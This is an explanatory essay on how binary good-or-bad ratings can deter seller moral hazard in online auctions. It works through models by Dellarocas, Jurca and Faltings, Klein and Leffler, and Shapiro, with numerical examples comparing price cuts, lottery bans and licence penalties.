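# Binary Ratings as Sanctions: When Good-or-Bad Feedback Makes Sellers Provide Costly Quality

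## What goes wrong when buyers pay before they know the quality?

A binary rating is a buyer's report on a purchase, positive if the quality was good and negative if it was bad. Online marketplaces show a summary of these ratings to later buyers. The most studied case is the auction site eBay, which also allows a neutral rating. The winning bidder pays a stranger, often in another country, who should then post the goods. As Jurca points out in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (2007), going to court over a missing parcel would usually cost more than the parcel, so the buyer's main protection is the seller's wish to keep a clean record.

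Economists call this problem moral hazard. The seller chooses how much effort to make after being paid, and the buyer cannot see that choice. Chrysanthos Dellarocas, at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, at the Swiss technical university EPFL, built the main models of whether a record of only plus and minus signs can make such a seller keep his promise. They drew on an older literature about why firms keep promises that no court enforces.

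### One sale

In Dellarocas (2003), *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, a seller offers a single item and promises good quality. Buyers bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each buyer does best to bid what she expects the item to be worth to her. After taking the money, the seller chooses between high effort, which costs him c, and low effort, which costs him nothing. The item turns out bad with probability alpha after high effort and with a larger probability, beta, after low effort. The buyer discovers the quality but not the seller's effort, and rates the sale. Good quality is worth w to the bidder whose bid sets the price, and bad quality is worth nothing to anyone.

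Consider a slightly simplified version of an example from Jurca. A seller of CDs pays $8 for a new disc and $1 for postage, so c is $9 if the alternative is to post nothing. A disc that plays properly is worth $13 to buyers, so w is $13. Jurca values a disc that skips at $2, but here it is treated as worthless to keep the example to two outcomes. The post loses one parcel in a hundred, and 5% of new discs skip in the buyer's player, so alpha is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.06. A seller who posts nothing always delivers bad quality, so beta is 1. A seller could also cheat less severely by sending a second-hand disc, which saves $3 and plays properly 60% of the time, so c is $3 and beta is about 0.41.

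Suppose first that buyers trust the seller to post a new disc. They bid 0.94 × 13, or about $12.23. He clears $3.23 if he posts the disc and the full $12.23 if he keeps it. Once he has been paid, his effort affects his payoff from this sale only through his costs, so he posts nothing. A higher price would not change his mind, because he would already have the money. Buyers can follow this reasoning, so they expect no effort. Bidders who expect high effort with probability s offer [s(beta − alpha) + (1 − beta)]w, which is (1 − beta)w when s is zero. With beta equal to 1, they offer nothing and no trade takes place.

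Withholding effort wastes value whenever (beta − alpha)w exceeds c, that is, whenever effort adds more to the item's expected value than it costs. The seller bears most of the loss, forgoing $3.23 per disc, because competition among bidders gives him nearly all the value of the sale. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of online rating systems, gives a second example, in which a low-quality product costs the seller 0 and is worth 1 to buyers, while a high-quality one costs 1 and is worth 3. The seller always cheats, buyers bid 1, and he earns 1. If he could commit to high quality in every sale, he would sell at 3 and keep 2, a payoff economists call the first best. Such a seller would want a system that punishes him for cheating, because buyers would then pay him more.

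### Two jobs for a rating

Ratings can help buyers in two ways, which Jurca and Faltings (2007) illustrate with a web service and a barber in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*. A web service handles every request with the same program on the same machines, so one customer's experience is a fair guide to the next one's. Ratings of the service have a signalling role, which is to help buyers learn something fixed about the seller. A barber decides with each customer whether to take care or to hurry. He gets paid for the shave either way, and hurrying leaves him time for another customer. Ratings of the barber have a sanctioning role, which is to leave him worse off later if he gives a careless shave today.

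Dellarocas studies the second job in isolation. All sellers are equally able and everyone knows their costs, so buyers are unsure only whether sellers will make the effort. This is called pure moral hazard, as in the title of the 2005 journal article, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*. Jurca adopts the same restriction but concedes that it does not match real markets exactly, since some sellers are more skilled than others. The defence is that almost anybody on eBay can post a parcel. That seems right, though the defence is weaker for shaves, which take more skill.

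Under pure moral hazard, the next buyer already knows the seller's ability, so she learns nothing about it from a negative rating. If the rating leads her to offer him less, it must be because she expects him to behave worse from now on.

### Selling again tomorrow

The seller's incentives change when he expects to make more sales to people who know how he treated earlier buyers. How much they change depends on the discount factor, delta, which is the weight, below 1, that he puts on the next sale relative to this one. Delta reflects both his impatience, since money next month is worth less to him than money now, and the chance that there will be no next sale. A steady profit of x per sale, starting now and continuing indefinitely, is worth x/(1 − delta) to him.

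In the simplest case, alpha is 0 and beta is 1, so luck plays no part and a bad item proves that the seller cheated. Suppose every buyer rates honestly, every later buyer sees the rating, and after one negative rating nobody pays this seller anything again. The buyers' refusal is reasonable because a seller who expects to earn nothing whatever he does will make no effort, and his goods will be worthless.

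Now take the seller at the moment the money reaches him. The price is already his, so it drops out of the comparison. If he makes the effort, he pays c now and keeps a business that earns w − c on each later sale, which is worth delta(w − c)/(1 − delta) to him today. If he cheats, he saves c and the business is gone. Honesty pays when

delta(w − c)/(1 − delta) ≥ c,

which simplifies to **w/c ≥ 1/delta**.

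For the CD seller, w/c is 13/9, or 1.44, so honesty is more profitable than cheating if delta is at least 0.69. A trader who sells every day has a delta very close to 1, and at 0.99 a margin of about 1% over cost is enough to keep him honest. Somebody clearing out an attic, who may never sell again, has a delta near zero, so the threat of losing future sales won't keep him honest.

The argument works only if buyers don't know which sale will be the last. Klein and Leffler (1981) explain why in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In a known last sale, the seller has no future sales to lose, so he cheats, and buyers who expect this pay only what low quality is worth. He then has nothing to lose by cheating in the sale before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. If buyers know that the seller will stop some day but not when, they can't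 reason backward this way because they can't identify the last sale. Some will still buy in the seller's last period and get cheated, but buying can be worthwhile on average.

### The price has to leave something to lose

The condition on w/c is hard to reconcile with the textbook picture of competition, in which new firms enter until price falls to cost. In Klein and Leffler's model, if a firm sells one customer worse quality than it promised, all customers learn of it by the next period, at no cost, and leave. Even then, a firm always cheats if its price equals its cost, because it would earn no profit by staying honest and so loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can verify before purchase.

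The remedy is a price above cost. The extra must be large enough that its value over all future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating, and Klein and Leffler describe it as "protection money" that consumers pay. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the exact amount, in a working paper whose published version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let r be the interest rate over the time between two sales. A firm that cuts quality and leaves the market earns the price minus the cost of the worst item it can get away with. A firm that stays honest earns the price minus the cost of good quality, now and in every later period. Honesty is at least as profitable when

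price ≥ cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of the worst item).

If the worst item costs nothing, the minimum price is (1 + r)c. Since delta is 1/(1 + r), this equals c/delta, the same threshold as before. With r at 10%, the CD seller needs at least $9.90 for a disc that costs him $9.

In Shapiro's formula, the premium rises with the gain from cheating and with the time buyers take to notice it. If tracked delivery, for example, stopped sellers from posting nothing, the cheapest way to cheat would be to send the second-hand disc, which costs $6 with postage, and the required price would fall to $9.30. Shapiro finds that a minimum quality standard benefits buyers who want high quality because it reduces the gain from cheating and therefore the premium. If buyers need n periods to notice bad quality, the factor 1 + r becomes (1 + r) to the power n, so at 1% per sale a lag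 of twenty sales raises the required margin from 1% to about 22%.

Competitors do not undercut the premium because buyers who know the seller's costs treat a lower price as proof that cheating pays, and stay away. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete instead by spending money they cannot recover if they close, for example on an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Firms enter and spend in this way until the premium yields only a normal return on the outlay. The price stays up, the profit disappears, and a firm that cheats loses its investment. In Shapiro's account, profit falls to zero because new firms have no reputation and must sell their first item at the price of the worst quality. The CD seller would give away a $9 disc and then earn a 90-cent premium on each later sale, a stream worth exactly $9 at 10% interest.

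Both accounts assume that buyers know what good quality costs to produce, since otherwise they could not tell whether a premium is large enough. Klein and Leffler accept that buyers usually do not know this, and suggest that conspicuous spending, including advertising, gives them indirect evidence of how much a firm has to lose. Deterrence also requires a limit on how far a cheating firm can expand before buyers catch on. With interest at 5%, some premium will deter cheating as long as the firm could not increase its output by more than twenty times its honest level. That is a safe assumption for a factory, but it may not be for an online seller who can take thousands of orders over a weekend and vanish.

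Dellarocas's rating model avoids the last problem by fixing sales at one item per period. It also has a single seller facing many bidders, so the price depends on what buyers will pay, and no new sellers enter to push it down. Dellarocas conjectures that several competing sellers would change little. If bidders value the item about equally, or are very numerous, the winner gains almost nothing in any auction, so she may as well pick one at random, and each seller can act as if he were the only one. This is plausible where bidders outnumber items. Where sellers outnumber bidders, the price could fall towards cost, and the seller's honesty would again depend on buyers distrusting low prices.

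### Exclusion by word of mouth

Klein and Leffler assume that news of cheating reaches everyone. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are the best-known historical case of traders who are said to have arranged this for themselves. They had to entrust goods to agents overseas whom they could not watch. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that they relied on a coalition whose members shared information about agents' conduct. As Jurca retells it, members dealt only with reputable partners, so an agent who lost his good name lost his trade with the whole community. One surviving letter is from Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo who had sold his partner's pepper for 133 shortly before the price rose and his own for 140 to 142. He put the proceeds of the later sale into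 the partnership's account, even though he was about to end the partnership. Jurca reads this as a sign that he cared about his reputation among other traders.

Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders could enforce contracts through collective exclusion without the law. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, find no example that shows a closed coalition operating, and argue that the traders combined reputation with ordinary courts. Greif rejects this in a reply, *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Legal business of any kind makes up less than 1% of the content of the surviving documents. Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce contracts.

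### What the rating models take for granted

A marketplace with a public record automates what the merchants did by letter. The basic rating model adds four assumptions to the account so far.

The seller is long-lived and cares about future sales, while each buyer buys once. eBay comes close to this. In data that Dellarocas's survey cites, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months. A buyer who will not return cannot punish a seller who cheats her, so only what she tells other buyers can discipline the seller.

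In the model, everyone knows c, w, alpha and beta. Dellarocas defends this assumption for online retail, where the seller chooses whether to ship and the remaining risks, such as damage in transit or a misread description, have little to do with who the seller is.

The model also assumes that buyers rate every sale and do so honestly. The defence of this assumption is admittedly weak, since a one-time buyer gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth, and filling in the form takes a little effort. Dellarocas notes that small payments could encourage honest reports.

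The last assumption makes ratings depend partly on luck again, which undermines the rule of permanent exclusion after one bad rating. With alpha at about 0.06, a CD seller who sends a new disc every time will receive his first negative after about seventeen sales on average, and the rule would then put him out of business permanently.

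## How can a single good-or-bad rating make effort worth its cost?

Permanent exclusion would eventually ruin even an honest seller, so Dellarocas replaces it with a lower price. A seller with a bad rating keeps trading, but later buyers bid less for his goods until a good rating restores the higher price. Dellarocas works out how much less buyers must bid to make effort worth its cost, and why they would bid less when none of them wants to punish the seller.

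### What buyers see

The seller now repeats the single sale indefinitely, with new bidders for each item. All that buyers know about his past is a number the marketplace displays, x, which is roughly the count of negatives among his last N ratings. Each winner's rating updates x before the next sale.

The count is only rough because each new rating replaces a randomly chosen one of the N ratings on file, rather than the oldest. Suppose a seller has 3 negatives among 10 ratings and receives another negative. There is a 70% chance that it replaces a positive, raising x to 4, and a 30% chance that it replaces a negative, leaving x at 3. Buyers see only the total, but the seller can remember the order in which his ratings came. Dellarocas makes replacement random so that this memory is of no use to him. If the oldest rating always went first, he would know when a negative was about to be dropped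 and could plan around it.

The set-up resembles eBay in 2003, which summarised a seller's ratings over the most recent six months, if we ignore neutral ratings and treat N as the number of sales a seller makes in that time. In the model, the seller pays for his effort after receiving the buyer's money, whereas many eBay traders buy their stock before listing it. Dellarocas notes that moving the cost to the start of the period doesn't change the solution.

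### One rating on display

The simplest version sets N to 1. Each new rating then replaces the old one, so x is 0 if the last buyer left a positive rating and 1 if she left a negative one.

The arithmetic is easier with rounder numbers than the CD seller's. Let c be 1, w be 3, alpha 0.1, beta 0.9 and delta 0.95, so a careful seller disappoints one buyer in ten and a careless seller satisfies one in ten by luck.

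Take the seller at the moment the money arrives. Cheating saves him c, which is 1. It also raises the chance of a negative rating from 0.1 to 0.9, and it has no other effect on his future. Let D stand for the amount by which a negative, compared with a positive, reduces the value of his business at the start of the next sale. Seen from today, that loss is worth delta × D, and cheating makes it more likely by beta − alpha. Effort is therefore at least as profitable as cheating when delta(beta − alpha)D ≥ c, that is, when

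**D ≥ c/[delta(beta − alpha)]**.

In the example, D must be at least 1/(0.95 × 0.8), or about 1.32.

Nobody fines the seller, so the loss can come only from lower bids, and bidders will bid less only if they expect less effort. As in the one-sale case, bidders who expect effort with probability s offer [s(beta − alpha) + (1 − beta)]w. They offer 2.70 if they are sure the seller will make an effort and 0.30 if they are sure the seller won't.

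When only the latest rating is displayed, the penalty for a negative lasts exactly one sale. The next rating replaces a positive or a negative alike, so sellers with either rating face the same choice with the same consequences. They differ only in the price they have just received, so D is the gap between the two prices.

The gap between bids after a positive and after a negative can last only if it is exactly 1.32. If it were larger, the seller would strictly prefer to make the effort after either rating, so bidders would offer 2.70 in both cases and the gap would disappear. If it were smaller, he would always cheat, bidders would offer 0.30 in both cases, and the gap would again disappear. At exactly 1.32, he is indifferent between effort and cheating, so he can always make the effort after a positive and make it only some of the time after a negative. Game theorists call this random choice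 a mixed strategy, and it makes sense only for a player who does equally well either way.

The seller's incentives determine the gap between the prices he gets after a positive and a negative rating, but not the prices themselves. He does best if buyers can count on effort whenever the last rating was positive. The price after a positive is then 2.70, and the price after a negative is 2.70 − 1.32, or about 1.38. Bidders offer 1.38 only if they expect effort after a negative with probability s, where 3(0.8s + 0.1) = 1.38, so s is about 0.45. If he instead made the effort 80% of the time after a positive and 25% of the time after a negative, the prices would be 2.22 and 0.90. The gap would still be 1.32, but he would earn less after either rating.

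| | Last rating positive | Last rating negative |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.70 | 1.38 |
| Probability of effort | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that the next rating is negative | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Value of the business before the sale | 31.5 | 30.2 |

The last row follows from the others. A careful sale at 2.70 leaves a profit of 1.70. One careful sale in ten still ends in a negative, which costs the seller 1.32 at the next sale, or 1.25 in today's money. That averages 0.125 per sale and leaves 1.575, so with no negative on display the business is worth 1.575/(1 − 0.95) = 31.5. With a negative on display it is worth 1.32 less, or about 30.2.

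A negative rating lowers the value of a seller's business by only about 4%, but that is enough to remove any gain from cheating. A seller with a positive rating takes in 2.70 on a sale. If he makes the effort, he spends 1 and has a 90% chance of a business worth 31.5 at the next sale and a 10% chance of one worth 30.18. The average is 31.37, which is worth 29.80 today, so his total is 2.70 − 1 + 29.80, or 31.50. If he cheats, he keeps the whole 2.70, but the chances are reversed. The average falls to 30.32, which is worth 28.80 today, and his total is again 31.50.

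### Punishment for accidents

In this equilibrium, a seller with a positive on display always makes the effort. When a negative follows, buyers bid less even though everybody can deduce that the item went bad by chance.

Buyers bid 1.38 because they correctly expect the seller to make the effort with probability 0.45 in the coming sale, not out of revenge. Dellarocas describes the seller as in effect "punishing himself". He gives himself a reason to be careful while his record is clean by being less careful when it is not.

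The rating system has to punish accidents as well as cheating, because buyers see quality but not effort. Any rule that forgave unlucky sellers would also forgive cheats, which would remove the incentive to make an effort. Dellarocas compares this result with Green and Porter's 1984 analysis of cartels whose members cannot observe one another's output. When the market price drops, the members have to start a price war, even though weak demand may be the cause, because otherwise each would be tempted to secretly sell more.

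Negatives therefore come in runs. After a negative, the seller cheats more than half the time, so the next rating is also negative 54% of the time, compared with 10% after a positive. Over many sales, he has a negative on display about 18% of the time and makes the effort in about 90% of sales.

The rating system doesn't force traders to behave this way. If bidders expect no effort, whatever the record shows, they offer 0.30 every time, so a positive rating has no value to the seller and he never makes the effort. Nobody has a reason to act differently, so this is also an equilibrium, and it exists for any values of c, w, alpha, beta and delta. The seller's business is then worth only 6, compared with 31.5. Dellarocas acknowledges that the game has many equilibria and looks for the one that gives the seller the most. Economists in this literature call such an equilibrium efficient, though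 it usually falls short of the first best. Dellarocas shows what a rating system makes possible, but assumes that traders will reach this equilibrium.

### More ratings on display

A real record shows more than one rating, and the main result, Proposition 3.1 in the working paper, covers a record of any length. The argument for N = 1 still works because, whichever old rating the marketplace randomly discards, a new negative leaves the seller with exactly one more negative on file than a new positive would. His temptation is the same at every x, so the penalty must be the same too. Each additional negative must reduce the value of his business by c/[delta(beta − alpha)], which is still 1.32 in the example.

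The price falls by less than that for each negative, because the damage now lasts for several sales. A given rating survives each update with probability 1 − 1/N. If one more negative lowers the price by g, its total cost is g now plus delta(1 − 1/N) times the same total cost from the next sale onwards. Setting this total equal to c/[delta(beta − alpha)] gives

g = (1 − delta + delta/N) × c/[delta(beta − alpha)].

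When N = 1, the bracket equals 1 and the entire penalty falls on one sale, as before. When N = 10, the bracket equals 0.145 and each negative rating lowers the price by about 19 cents.

Provided w/c is high enough, the most profitable equilibrium for the seller then has a simple form:

- With no negatives on display he always makes the effort, and the price is (1 − alpha)w.
- Each negative lowers the price by g and the probability of effort by g/[(beta − alpha)w].
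- With x negatives, his business is worth x × c/[delta(beta − alpha)] less than with none.

In the example with ten ratings on display, a seller with a clean record still gets a price of 2.70 and always exerts effort. With one negative, the price is 2.51 and the probability of effort is 0.92. With five, they are 1.75 and 0.60, and with ten, they are 0.79 and 0.21. A seller with ten negatives still trades, and his business is worth about 18.3. With a clean record it is worth 31.5, the same as when a single rating is on display.

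Dellarocas proves that the seller can't do better in any equilibrium by basing his behaviour on things buyers don't know, such as his effort in each past sale and every old rating, so he loses nothing by looking only at x. Dellarocas argues that this simplicity suits large marketplaces full of inexperienced traders. The argument is fair about what traders have to look at, which is a single number, but less convincing about what they have to calculate. A bidder needs c, w, alpha, beta, delta and N to know that one negative out of ten should cost the seller 19 cents.

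### When the margin is too thin

Effort adds more value than it costs when w exceeds c/(beta − alpha), which is 1.25 in the example. A rating system needs a higher w, for two reasons.

One is the cost of accidents. An honest seller gets some negatives by bad luck, and these cost him an average of alpha × c/(beta − alpha) per sale, or 0.125 in the example. If effort adds less than that to his profit before accidents are counted, he is better off making low effort and charging the lower price that goes with it. The break-even point is w/c = beta/(beta − alpha)², which is 1.41 here. If w were 1.30, effort would add 0.04 to the value of each sale after its cost, while accidents would take away 0.125. Dellarocas shows that below the break-even point, the best equilibrium has the seller always making low effort and buyers always paying (1 − beta)w, as they would without ratings.

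The other reason is that bids have a floor. Buyers cannot expect anything worse than no effort, so the price cannot fall below (1 − beta)w, and the whole penalty has to fit between that floor and the price for a clean record. With N = 1 it fits if w/c is above 1/[delta(beta − alpha)²], which is 1.64. For a record of any length the condition is

**w/c > [delta + N(1 − delta)]/[delta(beta − alpha)²]**.

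The required margin rises with N because a longer record spreads the penalty over more time. An impatient seller gives less weight to later losses, so the total penalty must be larger. With delta at 0.95, the required w/c is 2.38 for ten ratings and 4.03 for thirty, so the seller in the example, whose w/c is 3, meets the requirement at ten but not at thirty. For frequent sellers, delta is close to 1 and the length of the record hardly matters.

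If luck plays no part, so that alpha is 0 and beta is 1, the condition for a single displayed rating becomes w/c > 1/delta. That is essentially the threshold at which permanent exclusion deters cheating when there are no accidents. Accidents raise the threshold. The CD seller, with w/c at 1.44 and alpha at 0.06, needs a delta of about 0.78 when buyers see only his last rating, compared with 0.69 when a bad disc proved cheating. The condition is a version of the price premium in Klein and Leffler and in Shapiro, and it restricts the mechanism to markets where honest selling is profitable enough to be worth protecting.

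Dellarocas's proposition neither rules out cooperation nor describes it between the two thresholds, 1.41 and 1.64. With a single displayed rating, the seller always cheats in this range if everyone responds only to x, because the price would fall too little after a negative to deter cheating, even if buyers then expected no effort at all. A penalty that lasts longer than one sale, such as a ban, can still work in part of the range. The gap is small when luck matters little. With alpha at 0.01 and beta at 0.99, values Dellarocas thinks reasonable for eBay, it runs from about 1.03 to 1.04 for a frequent seller.

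Clearing the upper threshold guarantees the form of the equilibrium but not a high level of effort. Dellarocas plots a case with delta at 0.999, alpha at 0.1, beta at 1, w/c at 1.5 and thirty ratings on display. The threshold is 1.27, so the seller clears it comfortably, but the formulas imply that in the long run the seller has between 12 and 13 negative ratings out of 30 and makes the effort in only about 64% of sales. If w/c were 3, the seller would average about 5 negative ratings and make the effort 93% of the time. Effort is lower when w is small because the penalty depends on c and not on w. Buyers then have to expect a much bigger drop in effort to lower their bids by the required amount, and the seller's lapses lead to more negative ratings.

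### Does the seller's best equilibrium suit the buyers?

The proposition selects the equilibrium that is best for the seller. This is also a reasonable way to judge a system meant to protect buyers, because the interests of buyer and seller coincide within a single sale. The seller's profit rises with the probability of effort as long as (beta − alpha)w exceeds c. The winning bidder also gains from more effort, because she pays the second-highest bid and keeps the difference between that price and her own valuation. If she values a good item at 3.50 and the runner-up values it at 3, her expected gain is 0.45 after a positive rating and about 0.23 after a negative one. Marketplaces usually charge a percentage of the price, so the operator also profits from more effort, according to the University of Maryland's *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*.

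Over many sales, the seller's interests can differ from the buyers' because the seller discounts the future. With delta at 0.95, he puts nearly two thirds of the total weight on his first twenty sales, when a record that started clean is probably still fairly clean. The buyer in his two-hundredth sale cares just as much about quality as the buyer in his first. Dellarocas therefore claims only that the seller's best equilibrium is also best for buyers when delta is close to 1.

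The qualification makes some difference. A seller with a clean record values his business at 31.5 whether the marketplace displays one rating or ten. In the long run, though, he makes the effort in 90% of sales if it displays one and in only 78% if it displays ten. He is indifferent because the extra lapses come late and he discounts them, but later buyers have good reason to prefer a single rating. If delta is 0.999 instead, he makes the effort in about 91% of sales in both cases, and the conflict almost disappears. The claim that everyone wants the same thing is therefore safe for a shop that sells every day but weaker for an occasional trader.

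Buyers' gains also depend on how much their valuations differ, and these gains nearly disappear when there are many bidders. The working paper's conjecture about competing sellers was based on this. The 2005 article, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, proves that with many buyers, the single-seller results hold approximately when several sellers with different records auction identical goods at the same time.

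### Why would a one-time buyer tell the truth?

All of this assumes that the rating matches the quality. A buyer who has paid 2.70 and received a bad item cannot get her money back, and she will not buy from this seller again. If she leaves a negative rating, the next price falls by 1.32, but someone else will pay that price. If she leaves a positive rating or none, she is no worse off.

Honest rating is therefore only a weak best response, and Dellarocas writes that the assumption can be "weakly justified" for buyers who deal with a given seller only once. Even a slight outside incentive could lead such a buyer to lie or not rate at all. A positive rating instead of a negative one is worth 1.25 to the seller today, so he could afford to offer the buyer a partial refund in exchange for a positive rating.

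As a remedy, Dellarocas proposes paying buyers for their ratings in a way that makes honesty strictly better than lying. He considers this "not difficult" and cites a scheme by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which pays a buyer according to how well her report predicts another buyer's. A buyer who had a bad experience should think it more likely that others did too, so she expects to earn more by reporting it.

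Jurca and Faltings doubt that this carries over to sanctioning. It works for a web service, where one failure makes another more likely. When a seller decides afresh how to treat each buyer, one buyer's experience no longer predicts the next buyer's in this way, and the payments may fail to reward truthful reports. Their objection is especially strong in the efficient equilibrium. When the seller's displayed rating is positive, a buyer who receives a bad item knows that the seller made the effort and that the item was a one-in-ten accident. It tells her nothing about what the next buyer will receive beyond what the public record will show. Her expected payment for each possible report is then the same whether her item was good or bad, so any payment that made her strictly prefer to report a bad item truthfully would also make her report a good item as bad. A marketplace could still pay her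 for the time it takes to report.

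## Should a bad rating bring a ban, a lower price or a lost deposit?

A negative rating can lead to lower bids, but the marketplace can also ban the seller or take money from him, and the buyer may be able to sue. Whatever form the penalty takes, a negative must cost the seller at least c/[delta(beta − alpha)] at the next sale, or he will cheat. In the running example, where c is 1, w is 3, alpha is 0.1, beta is 0.9 and delta is 0.95, that is 1.32, or 1.25 in present value. The penalties differ in how profitable honest selling must be for them to work, and in whether anyone gains what the seller loses.

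### A ban decided by lottery

Jurca describes a mechanism, which he credits to Dellarocas, with only two reputations, good and bad. Every seller starts with a good reputation and keeps it after a positive rating. After a negative rating, his reputation turns bad with probability p, and the platform bans him permanently, so he earns nothing more. The platform has to enforce the ban because a careless seller still satisfies one buyer in ten, and some buyers might pay for that chance.

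Let V be the value of a business in good standing at the start of a sale. Cheating saves c and raises the chance of a negative by beta − alpha. A negative costs the seller p × V on average, so he makes the effort when delta(beta − alpha)pV ≥ c. The mildest ban that works therefore has

**p = c/[delta(beta − alpha)V]**.

Here p is the share of the business's value that a negative should cost the seller. V depends on p, because a harsher ban makes the business worth less, but the formula sets pV at 1.32, which is enough to find V. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the price cut. A careful sale leaves a profit of 1.70, accidents reduce that by 0.125 on average, and V is again 31.5. So p is 1.32/31.5, or about 4.2%.

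Each sale then carries a 0.42% risk of a ban for a careful seller and a 3.8% risk for a careless one. Multiplying the difference by the business's present value of 29.9 gives exactly 1, the amount a seller saves by cheating.

An honest seller is banned after an average of 1/(0.1 × 0.042), or about 240 sales, by which time he has about 24 negatives. If his delta of 0.95 means he has a 5% chance of quitting after each sale, he will usually quit long before that, and the platform will ban fewer than one honest seller in ten. A busier seller has more to lose from a ban, so a smaller threat is enough. With delta at 0.99, p falls to 0.8% and an honest seller is banned after about 1,250 sales on average.

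The ban matches the price cut because a certain loss of 1.32 and a 4.2% chance of losing 31.5 have the same average loss. This assumes that the seller cares only about averages. A seller who depends on his shop for a living would probably fear the small chance of a large loss more, so the ban would deter him more strongly and also make honest trading more worrying.

The ban has a practical advantage over the price cut, which requires the seller to be exactly indifferent between effort and cheating and to cheat some of the time while he has a negative on display. Under the ban, every seller still trading always makes the effort, every buyer pays 2.70, and the platform can set p a little above the minimum to be safe. With p at 5%, the business is still worth about 31, and the threat would deter cheating by a seller whose effort costs 10% more than the platform believes. But much harsher bans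 make an honest seller's business worth much less. If every negative led to a ban, he would last only ten sales on average and his business would be worth 11.7.

### The margin each penalty needs

The two penalties have equal payoffs only when both are feasible, and the ban is feasible at lower profit margins. For any margin w, with the other numbers unchanged, a business under the mildest ban is worth (0.9w − 1.125)/0.05. Since p cannot exceed 1, the business must be worth at least 1.32, the amount a negative must cost the seller. The lowest feasible w is also 1.32, by coincidence, and at that margin the platform would have to ban a seller after his first negative.

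A ban that deters cheating may still leave the seller worse off than constant low effort would. Accidents cost him as much on average under the ban as under the price cut, so he again does better than with constant low effort only if w is above 1.41. At a w of 1.35, the ban would keep him careful, but his business would be worth 1.8, compared with 2.7 if he sold carelessly to buyers who expected it.

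The price cut based on the last rating still needs w to be at least 1.64, because the price for certain effort, 0.9w, must exceed the price for no effort, 0.1w, by at least 1.32. The table gives the general formulas.

| Condition | Minimum w/c | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effort adds more value than it costs | 1/(beta − alpha) | 1.25 |
| A ban can deter cheating | [1 − delta(1 − beta)]/[delta(beta − alpha)(1 − alpha)] | 1.32 |
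| Honest selling pays more than constant low effort | beta/(beta − alpha)² | 1.41 |
| A price cut after the last rating can deter cheating | 1/[delta(beta − alpha)²] | 1.64 |

When w is between 1.41 and 1.64, a ban can keep the seller careful but a price cut based on the last rating cannot. If w is 1.5, a 29% chance of a ban after each negative keeps him careful and makes his business worth 4.5, compared with 3 if he always cheated. But even an honest seller would last only about 34 sales.

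A ban deters cheating in more cases than a price cut because it also takes away the 0.1w that buyers will pay even a seller they expect to cheat. If a careless seller never delivers good quality, so that beta is 1, buyers pay him nothing and the two deterrence thresholds are identical. For a CD seller who cheats by posting nothing, a ban is therefore no better a deterrent than a price cut. With the values Dellarocas suggests for eBay, the thresholds for a frequent seller lie between 1.02 and 1.04, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more when luck plays a large part or when the price depends on a long record. In the running example, a price cut spread over ten ratings needs a margin of 2.38.

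### What a ban costs everyone else

A ban hurts buyers as well as the seller, because they lose a careful seller and he loses profitable trade. If nobody equally able takes his place, society loses the full 1.70 on every sale he would have made. Every honest seller is eventually banned after an accident and an unlucky draw, so the market empties.

If an equally able seller replaces the banned one at once, society loses nothing, because the newcomer gains what the banned seller loses and buyers get full effort every time. The price cut never does as well, because it relies on the seller actually being careless some of the time. In the long run the seller cheats in about 10% of sales. Each lapse wastes 1.40, the value effort would have added minus its cost, so the average loss is about 0.14 per sale.

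These figures imply, as a rough rule, that society loses less from one ban every 240 sales than from the price cut if a replacement arrives within the time it takes to make about twenty sales. Replacement that fast seems likely on a large marketplace for ordinary goods but may not be in a specialist trade. If many replacements are waiting, though, competition among them could push the price towards cost and leave each seller with too little to lose from a ban.

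### Buying the way back in

Jurca suggests letting banned sellers pay a fee to start again with a good reputation. The fee should equal the value of that reputation, 31.5 in the example. The threat is unchanged, because a seller who pays 31.5 for a business worth 31.5 is no better off than one who stays out. But trade continues, and the platform collects the value that a ban would destroy.

A smaller fee also works if the platform raises p to keep the product of the two at 1.32. A fee of 13.2 would need a 10% chance of a ban, and a fee of 1.32 would need a ban every time, which would make the ban an ordinary fine. A smaller fee is easier to pay. Few sellers who make 1.70 on a sale will have 31.5 in cash, and those who cannot pay will leave even if they are honest.

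The lottery also has to be fair, which traders cannot easily check. About 23 of every 24 negative ratings have no visible effect, so a buyer who reports a bad item will usually see the seller carry on as before. The other one leads to a ban, and the banned seller may have done nothing wrong. Jurca worries that buyers and sellers would start to doubt the platform's honesty. A buy-back fee gives them more reason to, since the platform then earns money from every ban. The platform could tie the draw to a number it does not control, such as a public lottery result, but Jurca considers it impractical to rely on an indisputable random device. He turns instead to prices based on recent ratings, where every rating has a definite effect, and accepts that they work only at higher margins.

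### A licence that negatives use up

Bans and price cuts can take away only future profit, so they are weak against a seller with thin margins or few sales ahead of him. Jurca and Faltings propose a penalty that does not depend on future profit. The seller buys a licence from the platform before he starts trading. Each negative rating destroys part of it, he must pay again once none is left, and he can sell any unused part when he quits.

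Suppose the licence costs 12.50 and each negative rating cancels a tenth of its value. Cheating saves the seller 1 but raises the chance of losing 1.25 by 0.8, an expected loss of 1, so he gains nothing by it. This result doesn't depend on w or delta. Someone clearing out an attic who will never sell again therefore has the same reason to post the parcel as a full-time dealer, provided the platform waits for the last rating before buying back what remains of the licence.

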